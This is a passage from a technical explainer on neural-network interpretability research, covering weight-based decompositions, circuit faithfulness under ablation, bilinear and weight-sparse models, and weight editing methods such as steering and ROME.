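To compare readability, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained on layer outputs, and better than those trained on predictions. Without this cutoff, VPD scored much lower. The cutoff seems fair because it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. But other automatic readability scores are nearly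 as high for models with random weights as for trained ones, so this result is only weak evidence that the subcomponents match the model's computation.

VPD was clearly better than the transcoders at avoiding feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Each time, about 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. The any-combination requirement probably explains VPD's stable count, since it penalises narrow copies of a single mechanism.

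A second test of splitting is less convincing. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, meaning a write direction with a cosine similarity above 0.5. For the smallest and largest VPD decompositions, the figure was only 2.7%. However, a piece with no match at all can't count as split, and VPD's pieces often differ from run to run. The table shows how similar each piece was, on average, to its closest match in a run with another random seed:

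| | Average similarity to the closest match |
|---|---|
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on predictions | 0.44 |

Two VPD runs give noticeably different lists of pieces, although their whole matrices are much more similar than untrained ones, which score 0.01. The inconsistency seems to depend more on the training objective than on the choice between weights and activations, since transcoders trained on predictions are also inconsistent. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how seriously to take these figures, but they suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a researcher can use one set of pieces to explain the model but shouldn't call it the model's only set of mechanisms.

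### An attention score as a sum over pairs

VPD can also split attention layers, which transcoders can't easily do. A head's score for a query position i and a key position j is the dot product of W_Q x_i and W_K x_j. Suppose each query subcomponent c reads along v_c and writes along u_c, and each key subcomponent d reads along r_d and writes along p_d. Ignoring the small remainders, the two matrices are

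W_Q = Σ_c u_c v_c^T

W_K = Σ_d p_d r_d^T

Putting these sums into the dot product gives

score = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · x_i) (u_c · p_d) (r_d · x_j)

Each term belongs to one pair of subcomponents. The outer factors measure how strongly the query subcomponent responds at position i and the key subcomponent at position j. The middle factor measures how well their write directions match and depends only on the weights. If the three factors are 2, 0.5 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. The SAE-based formula described earlier also sums over pairs, but its directions come from a dictionary fitted to activations.

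A pair can act in several heads at once. The write vector of a query or key subcomponent has 768 numbers, 128 for each of the six heads, so the middle factor differs from head to head while the outer factors stay the same. If the middle factor is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the pair above adds 3 to the first head's score and 1.2 to the second's. Layer 1 uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, giving 720 pairs, few enough to examine them all.

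The middle factor also depends on distance, because the model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. Suppose a pair's write directions lie in a plane, 30 degrees apart, and each extra token of distance turns one of them by 30 degrees, with the first turn bringing them into line. Their match is then 0.87 for a token attending to itself, 1 for the previous token, 0.87 for the one before that, 0 at a distance of four and −0.5 at five. Real heads combine many such rotations at different speeds, so a pair's match can be higher for recent tokens whatever the text contains.

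### One computation in several heads

Head 1 in layer 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would usually call it a previous-token head and treat it as where the model attends to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues instead looked at the layer's largest query subcomponent and largest key subcomponent, which the model needs on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. The weights of both subcomponents are largest in head 1 but substantial in other heads too. In several heads, the two interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively further back.

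The researchers tested whether this pair causes the behaviour by ablating the layer's query subcomponents and measuring the average attention at each distance. Removing the large one sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any of the others made no noticeable difference. On individual texts, subtracting only this pair's contribution from the scores also eliminated the attention to recent tokens. This is good evidence that a single query-key pair produces the behaviour in all these heads.

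It is less clear why the model uses several heads for this. Each head can copy information from only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads together could copy more about the previous token than one. The dimensions that the heads read from overlap about as little as those of random matrices. This fits the explanation, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence weak.

The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which the model needs on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, newlines and words like "and". Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while other heads attend only to recent ones. Head 1 also takes part, so like many heads it has more than one function, and it shares both functions with other heads.

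A subcomponent can also respond strongly without being needed. One query subcomponent in layer 1 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but the model needs it mainly after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem", and usually not in "he was excited". This is because, by the pair formula, it matches strongly with only two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mostly to "there". If neither word has appeared, the query subcomponent has nothing to attend to. The pair for "it" is also somewhat crude, because it often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

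### How the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To trace this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues built an attribution graph with subcomponents as its nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t is

attribution = (rate at which a_t changes with a_s) × a_s × g_s

where a is a subcomponent's activation, its read direction's dot product with the input, and g is its causal importance. They calculate the rate from gradients but block every route through other subcomponents, so it covers only direct effects. If the rate is 0.5, the source's activation is 4 and its importance is 1, the edge is 2.

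A typical prompt involves hundreds of subcomponents. To find those that matter for "her", the researchers trained a new set of importances for this one prediction, keeping as few pieces as possible while keeping the probability of "her" high. When they tested each candidate set only with everything else switched off, six pieces were left, forming two pathways:

- Two pieces of the layer 0 MLP respond to "princess". A value piece and an output piece in layer 3 attention then carry the information that the subject is female to the position of "lost".
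- Two pieces of the layer 2 MLP respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

This is the kind of short, sensible story that circuit research hopes to find. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But when the researchers pruned again while searching for damaging combinations, they had to keep 150 pieces. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set:

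| Pieces kept on | All others off | Others on by random amounts | Others set to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces fail completely when the search can choose the settings of the other pieces. Pruning with random masks left 14 pieces, but the damaging settings again reduced the probability to below 0.0005. Even the graph with 150 pieces is incomplete, since the probability falls below the original 0.586.

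The six-piece version also attends to "princess" differently from the full model. It has no query or key pieces. Christensen and Smith point out that a head without them still attends, but evenly, because softmax turns all-zero scores into equal weights. It therefore gives "princess" the same attention as "The" and "lost". In the 150-piece graph, layer 3 attends to "princess" through query and key pieces that are active on almost every token and make the model attend to the previous token.

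The results for "The prince lost" are similar. The model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512, six pieces are enough to reproduce this, and the robust graph has 160. Of the 150 pieces in the princess graph, 95 also appear in this one at the same positions. The pieces that carry information from "prince" are less specific to one gender than those for "princess". Using the prince's six pieces on the princess prompt makes the model predict "his". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts male pronouns by default unless something in the text indicates otherwise.

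### What circuits found by masking leave out

Three invented pieces show how a small circuit can give the right answer and still be a poor explanation. Piece A adds 3 to the score for "her", B adds 5 to the score for "his", and C subtracts 5 from the score for "his". If these are the only two candidates, the probabilities are:

| Pieces on | Score for "her" | Score for "his" | Probability of "her" |
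|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A and B | 3 | 5 | 0.12 |
| A and C | 3 | −5 | Over 0.99 |

The model gives the right answer only because C cancels B, but testing A alone suggests that B and C are irrelevant. A search for damaging combinations would find A and B without C, and training would then have to keep C as well. With A and C on and B off, the probability is higher than in the full model. This may be why the 150 pieces alone give "her" a probability of 1.000. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise conclude that the six pieces leave out whatever suppresses other predictions.

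A circuit that does much better than the full model is therefore suspect. The pruning rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the original probability of 0.586, so it carries no penalty for dropping pieces that favour other words. Circuits pruned without the search often reached nearly 100% accuracy.

Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research on circuits, because most methods use masks to choose parts but never search for the worst combination of parts to ablate. The neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement described earlier passed two tests, one that ablated everything outside the circuit and one that ablated only the circuit, but neither test covers the combinations in between.

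The larger graph could also be too large. When the search works on a single prompt, it can exploit interference that happens to exist on that prompt, so some of the 150 pieces may only be holding back noise. But a second example suggests that the search gives the more accurate picture. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, and the robust graph has 158 pieces. The researchers removed the graph's layer 1 attention output pieces in three settings:

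| Setting | Probability of ">" after the removal |
|---|---|
| The full model | 0.015 |
| The graph, with all other pieces off | About 1.000 |
| The graph, with all other pieces set to do damage | 0.021 |

The full model clearly depends on these pieces. Switching off everything outside the graph hides this, and the search for damaging settings reveals it.

Small circuits are still useful for finding the main pathways. Removing the layer 3 output piece of the princess circuit from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so that piece matters. In the bracket example, pruning without the search left 14 pieces, including two in the MLPs of layers 2 and 3. Removing both from the full model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 and raises the probabilities of other closing symbols. The model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer identifies which kind.

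The bracket graph also shows two attention layers working in sequence. Layer 1 carries information about the opening bracket forward, partly through the query piece that attends to recent tokens. That information helps activate a query in layer 2 that attends to opening symbols. When the researchers removed the layer 2 output pieces, the probability of ">" fell to 0.02 and that of ")" rose from 0.08 to 0.28, so layer 2 helps the model identify the bracket.

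### From a graph to an algorithm

An attribution graph shows how strongly one piece of the model influenced another on a prompt. Even a perfect graph couldn't be run as an algorithm, because calculating the model's output would still require the model. Bushnaq and colleagues want explanations that state the function connecting the pieces, but they don't have these yet.

Suppose one piece contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −2, so the neuron outputs 1. The graph would have edges of 3 and −2, which add up correctly. But removing the first piece lowers the output by only 1, because ReLU turns the remaining −2 into 0. Predicting this requires the ReLU rule, which the edges don't contain.

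Gradients can be even more misleading with softmax. If an attention head's scores for two positions are 10 and 0, the head gives almost all its attention to the first, and a small change in either score has almost no effect. The gradient is therefore close to zero, although removing whatever produced the 10 would cut the first position's share of the attention to half. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs can underestimate such effects.

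The researchers have begun to study how subcomponents interact at the MLP neurons. Their preliminary results suggest that the interactions are simpler than the worst case. They speculate that the training encourages this, because it would be hard to make many subcomponents removable if they all affected one another, but they consider the evidence far from definitive. They traced the graphs by hand for only a few prompts, and didn't try to explain all 150 pieces of the princess graph.

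### Results from other models and researchers

Christensen and Smith applied the earlier method, SPD, to transformers in November 2025. Their copying model was simple enough that they could check the expected steps directly. In one step, a token has to attend to the token before it. The key matrix does this by matching each token's representation to the next position. When they removed the position information from the query, the attention between the two tokens fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

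The decomposed copying model had almost the same outputs as the original, but its attention patterns differed in the first layer. The KL divergence between the two models' patterns was 0.385 in that layer, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This difference isn't necessarily an error, because only one position in the first layer matters for the task.

In GPT-2 Small, two subcomponents in the first MLP layer were active only on parts of the name "Kobe Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods". Removing these directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport and left unrelated facts largely unaffected. For Bryant, removing a direction at both the first and the last name had the largest effect, probably because "Kobe" alone already suggests basketball. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf,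 so the removal had suppressed the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

These removals are better evidence than the total of 96 active subcomponents because they test the original model. The total comes from a method that didn't search for damaging combinations, so it may be too low for the same reason as the six-piece circuit.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner reused the published VPD decomposition of the small language model to compare ways of grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms. Grouping subcomponents that are important on the same tokens worked better than grouping them by the gradients or geometry of their effects. In toy models with known mechanisms, this method recovered the right groups almost perfectly. The study isn't fully independent, since it appears on the website of Goodfire, where several of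 VPD's developers work.

Mayner also tried the groups on new prompts about brackets and pronouns. For "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the selected groups made "her" over a million times less likely. Switching on only those groups restored 99.9% of the difference in log-probability between having all groups on and all off. These results support the finding that the pieces matter for such predictions. But the second test switches everything else off, and the six-piece princess circuit also did well on that kind of test. The groups also disrupted unrelated text more than the alternatives, so they may include parts that the model also uses for many other purposes.

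Whether VPD works on much larger models is uncertain. Training the importance function alone took about twice as much computing as training the model, if computing is roughly proportional to weights times tokens. The function has eight times as many weights as the model, and the decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for training the model.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a version of VPD that takes much less computing because it recovers only the mechanisms a model uses on a chosen set of texts. Cao and colleagues, who propose a competing method, write that in models larger than the four-layer one, VPD's pieces are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing.

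## Do simpler nonlinearities or sparser weights make the computation easier to read?

Both changes make small models easier to read. If a layer multiplies two projections of its input instead of applying a ReLU, researchers can use its weights to work out everything it computes. If training keeps most weights at zero, some circuits are small enough to draw in full. But both approaches change the network, so it is unclear how much they reveal about ordinary networks.

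### A different linear map in each region

As the two-neuron layer worked through earlier showed, a ReLU layer's weights alone don't settle which linear map it applies. In that layer, the first neuron is on when x_1 is greater than x_2, and the second when x_1 + x_2 is above zero. These two boundaries cut the plane into four regions:

| Neurons on | Example input | Layer acts as the matrix with rows | Output |
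|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (3, 2) | (3, 1) and (2, −4) | (11, −2) |
| Second only | (2, 3) | (2, 2) and (−1, −1) | (10, −5) |
| First only | (2, −3) | (1, −1) and (3, −3) | (5, 15) |
| Neither | (−3, −2) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture proposed using such regions, which they call polytopes, as units of explanation. They label each region with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off, so (3, 2) is in region 11 and (2, 3) is in region 01. Crossing one boundary switches one neuron on or off, which adds or removes one rank-one piece of the matrix. Black and colleagues therefore expected the network to treat inputs in neighbouring regions similarly, and inputs with similar meanings to fall in nearby regions.

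Regions also explain why the effect of a direction in activation space can change as the activation along it grows. Suppose we add a constant of −2 to the first neuron's input. At (3, 2) the neuron is now off, and the output is (10, −5). Tripling the input to (9, 6) turns the neuron on, and the output is (31, −12), which points in a different direction from (10, −5).

In GPT-2 and an image classifier, Black and colleagues found that most clusters of nearby activations had a single meaning. They could also find such clusters from the codes alone. But many ordinary directions seemed to have a single meaning too, so these tests gave no strong reason to stop using directions. There are also far too many regions to study one by one. A layer with 3,072 ReLU neurons has more than 10^900 conceivable codes, although inputs can't reach all of them. With GELU, the map changes gradually, so there are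 no exact regions.

Most of this variety may not matter, as Bushnaq and colleagues' preliminary results on how subcomponents interact at neurons suggest. The alternative is to train networks that don't have this problem.

### Replacing the nonlinearity with a product

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without the nonlinearity on its gate. Each neuron multiplies two projections of the input, (w · x)(v · x). With w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), this gives

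(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2) = x_1² − x_2²

The same formula holds for every input, giving 5 at (3, 2) and −5 at (2, 3). The Jacobian, (2x_1, −2x_2), still changes with the input, but the weights determine exactly how it changes.

We can also write the neuron as x^T B x, where B = w v^T has rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). The off-diagonal entries, −1 and 1, both multiply x_1 x_2, so their contributions cancel. Replacing each with their average, 0, gives a symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1).

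Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, apply this to whole layers. They choose an output direction, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5, and add up the neurons' matrices in proportion to how much each neuron writes along it. They then split the resulting symmetric matrix into eigenvectors e_i, directions at right angles that the matrix only stretches or flips, with eigenvalues λ_i:

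output = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

For the single neuron above, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Its weights point along the diagonals, but it compares the sizes of the two inputs. Gated neurons in ordinary models are nearly bilinear when strongly active, so they also have two effective encoders.

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on one-layer classifiers of handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the top eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top and the segment at the bottom. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. When a model had overfitted, its eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the model, the researchers used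 these eigenvectors to construct patterns that made it misread digits.

Language models are harder because the middle layers have no obvious output directions. Pearce and colleagues took output directions from SAEs trained on a six-layer bilinear model of children's stories. One latent promotes positive words such as "good" when the input contains both a negation and a latent for negative words. A layer can detect both by multiplying their activations. This product is a difference of two squares, as in a gated neuron, so it takes two eigenvectors with equal and opposite eigenvalues. If only one of the pair is present, the two terms cancel. The matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. When the latent was active, these two terms alone had a correlation of 0.76 with its activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but across three models most latents had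 a correlation above 0.75 with a two-eigenvector approximation.

That result depended heavily on how long they trained the SAE. In a 16-layer model, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, but reduced the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. The comparison with the weights therefore showed a large difference between SAEs that was barely visible in reconstruction error, the usual measure.

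### What bilinear layers cost

Using bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only slightly. With the same amount of training data, Pearce and colleagues' small language models had a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the gated MLP in many current models. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, found that the two kinds of layer performed about equally well in models with roughly 500 million parameters. Models that also replaced softmax attention with a bilinear version needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss.

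These comparisons are quite uncertain. The bilinear attention models had about 10% more parameters, and smaller ones did much worse, perhaps because Riggs used settings tuned for softmax. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse than SwiGLU in some settings, and proposes a different function meant to close the gap while keeping the weights readable.

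Further training can also convert existing models to a simpler nonlinearity. SwiGLU's gate multiplies its input by sigmoid(βx). With β = 0, the sigmoid is always one half, so the gate becomes linear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and kept training it. After 400 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than with the same extra training and an unchanged gate, and the gap was still shrinking. However, this only lets one read the weights of the converted model, not those of the original.

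Readable algebra also doesn't guarantee meaningful parts. Eigenvectors have to be at right angles, so they have the same limitation as SVD when features overlap, and *Weight-based Decomposition* says they are unlikely to be fully monosemantic. Stacking layers also makes the formulas grow quickly. One bilinear layer computes products of two inputs, two layers products of four, and three layers products of eight.

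*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) introduces tensor similarity, a measure that compares two models exactly without writing out these huge formulas. It is 1 when the models compute the same function up to a positive scale, however their weights are arranged. For example, it is 1 when comparing the neuron above with a pair of neurons that compute x_1² and −x_2². It can be calculated layer by layer from the weights, without any data.

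To test it, they trained a classifier of house numbers to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. This worked on 96% of such images and left accuracy on normal images intact. They then measured how sharply each method separated versions of the model from before and after this training:

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
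| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only for someone who already knew about the diamond. Tensor similarity showed that the model had changed and that the change involved the digit 9. It didn't identify the diamond, and it also needed versions of the model from before the change. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that most state-of-the-art architectures don't allow this calculation.

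### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, keep the usual nonlinearities but remove most of the connections. At each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The activation-sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, limits how many neurons are active and leaves the weights dense. With so few nonzero weights, a weight-sparse model has little room for weights that are only side effects of superposition. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this the approach's main advantage.

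The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. A circuit's nodes are neurons or single channels, and its edges are nonzero weights. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every node outside it at that node's average activation.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

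- In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones.
- Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening quote. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of quote to the end of the string.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in this circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about a circuit for counting brackets, whose six channels have 283 connections.

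On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. Removing only the circuit also badly damaged performance on the task. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics chips process numbers in blocks, so scattered zeros save little work. Gao and colleagues don't expect to match the ability of frontier models this way, and they have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

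The circuits may also leave out part of what the model does. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits. Drori then made up a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Using the same pruning method, Drori found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for predicting "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

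In the real pronoun task, the full model has a head that attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit instead attends to all words equally, and gets the right answer because its value nodes barely respond to anything except names. The six-piece "princess" circuit had the same flaw. Drori attributes this to the pruning rather than the sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller and perhaps less faithful circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Someone should still check the 16-fold difference with a stricter pruning method.

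### Can a single weight be explained?

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) tested whether one short rule can describe when a weight matters across text like the model's training data.

They set a single MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't:

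recovery = share of the lost performance regained where the rule applies

inverse = share regained everywhere else

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0001 higher, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0008 higher, the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half the tokens. A random rule that applies to half the tokens would score only about 0.5.

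The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights passed. The last column is the strictest test, which requires a reliably high average over ten further pieces of text:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten more pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
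| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two Drori models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Stronger language models found more rules, with differences of up to 30 percentage points, but the four models ranked in the same order. In sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal did the most damage passed the strictest test.

Part of the gap may arise because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one often has an effect too small to measure reliably. A weight without a good rule may still have a definite function that it shares with hundreds of others.

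The rules can also separate jobs that a neuron's activation mixes. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seems simply to detect numbers, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit ones.

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also use only nearby tokens, so they can't express, for instance, that a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back. Some of the remaining weights may therefore need richer rules.

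### What these models show about ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues think that sparse and dense models may share many of the same basic circuits. The same tokens tend to be hard for both, about as consistently as for two dense models trained with different seeds. The bracket-counting circuit in their sparse model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list dilutes the average, so the model closes a nested list with one bracket instead of two. They found that dense models of similar ability make the same mistake, which suggests that they also average this signal, although nobody has traced this in their weights.

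To link sparse and dense models more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between it and an existing dense model. In the sparse model, they switched a channel that represents quote type from double to single, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change, meant to make a line of code end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

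These experiments show that the two models represent some of the same information. But each bridge is a kind of SAE fitted to activations, so it can connect matching activations even if the two models' weights produce them differently.

Findings from sparse models may not generalise to dense ones, because sparse training discourages the overlap that makes ordinary weights hard to read. A sparse circuit might therefore correctly describe what a dense model computes without showing which of the dense model's weights perform the computation, as with Korznikov and colleagues' dense imitation of a sparse layer. Gao and colleagues also warn that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

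Bilinear layers are closer to current practice than sparse models are, since many models already have gated MLPs, which differ from bilinear layers mainly in applying a nonlinear function to the gate. Methods developed on bilinear models are therefore more likely to carry over, at least approximately, to individual layers of those models. For sparse models, the missing experiment is to test whether the dense model's own weights carry out the same steps as a circuit found through a bridge.

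## Can an explanation be used to edit the weights?

Researchers have used explanations to edit weights with rank-one updates, changing single facts in language models and making an image model ignore misleading backgrounds. But some of these edits work equally well in layers that, according to the explanation, don't store the fact, so a successful edit is weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems.

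### What each kind of account allows

The simplest way to act on an explanation of activations is steering. A researcher finds a direction v that seems to represent something, such as a positive tone, and adds m copies of it to an activation while the model runs. If a layer computes Wx + b, where b is its constant term or bias, steering turns this into

Wx + (b + m v)

Xu, Wu and colleagues point out in *Why Steering Works* (2026) that adding a steering vector is the same as changing the bias. Steering is therefore a kind of weight edit, but a limited one, because it adds the same vector for every input. A researcher can choose to steer only at certain tokens, but that choice is made outside the model, and a fixed bias can't reproduce it.

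A change that depends on the input needs an edit to the matrix. Adding the rank-one matrix a r^T to W changes the output by

(r · x) a

Like any rank-one piece, this edit has no effect on inputs at right angles to r. It needs a direction to read as well as the direction to write that steering uses. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune models, keeps the original matrix fixed and trains a small number of such rank-one matrices to add to it. For a down matrix in the 67-million-parameter model that VPD split, a steering vector has 768 numbers, a rank-one change has 3,840 and the full matrix has 2.4 million.

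Changing a transcoder latent usually has no exact counterpart in the model's weights. Suppose a latent's activation is ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 2) and it writes along (2, −1). At the input (2, 3) its activation is 3, so clamping it to zero subtracts (6, −3) from the layer's output. At (1, 0.5) the latent is already off, so clamping does nothing. A rank-one edit that reads along (1, 1) and writes along (2, −1) has no threshold, so it would subtract (10, −5) at the first input and (3, −1.5) at the second. An extra neuron could reproduce the clamp, but it would make the layer wider than the original. The only exception is a latent that copies one of the layer's own neurons.

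*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure with an SAE, which is to convert the activations into latents, change one latent and convert them back. The SAE then has to keep running alongside the model. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such explanations are hard to turn into precise edits of the parameters because their functional form doesn't match the model's. Changing a subcomponent changes the model directly, because the subcomponent is part of one of the model's original weight matrices.

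Editing weights doesn't by itself avoid the side effects of steering. Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors, LoRA and direct training of one layer's weights in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each prompt they took two matching answers, one with the desired trait and one with its opposite, and calculated

preference = ln(P_with / P_opposite)

utility = ln(u / (1 − u)), where u = P_with + P_opposite

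If the two answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, preference is 1.10 and utility is −0.41. If an intervention changes them to 0.1 and 0.01, preference rises to 2.30, but utility falls to −2.09 because the model mostly produces something else. With all three methods, preference rose with the strength of the intervention and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong interventions push activations out of the region where the later layers can handle them. This is an assumption, though curves based on it fit the measurements well.

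### A rank-one edit by hand

In the earlier matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), one piece reads the second input and writes (0, 3). To make the second input affect the first output instead, we keep that piece's read direction and change the vector it writes from (0, 3) to (3, 0). The resulting matrix has rows (2, 3) and (0, 0).

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
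| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 0.1) | (2, 0.3) | (2.3, 0) |

The edit changes the output for (0, 1) as intended and leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged. But the input (1, 0.1) is almost the same as (1, 0), and its output shifts by (0.3, −0.3) because the input overlaps slightly with the read direction. In a model with superposition, many unrelated features overlap slightly with any given direction, so some leakage is hard to avoid. The size of the leak at the edited layer is easy to calculate for any activation, but its effect on the model's answer also depends on the later nonlinearities.

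### Rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, rank-one model editing (ROME). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- once normally, when it predicts "Seattle"
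- once with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer
- once with the same noise, but with one activation restored to its normal value

If restoring an activation brings back the right answer, that activation probably carries information about the fact. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of these points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

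Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers work as a memory. The hidden activations at the end of the subject's name act as a key k, and the down matrix W converts this key into a value that contains facts about the subject. To insert a new fact, they change W so that the same key produces a new value v:

W' = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k)^T

Λ = (v − W k) / (k^T C⁻¹ k)

They get k by averaging the hidden activations over texts that end with the subject's name. They use gradient descent to find v, an output that makes the model predict the new answer without changing how it continues a phrase like "Space Needle is a". The matrix C measures how strongly keys from Wikipedia text vary along each direction, and it makes the edit avoid directions where they vary strongly.

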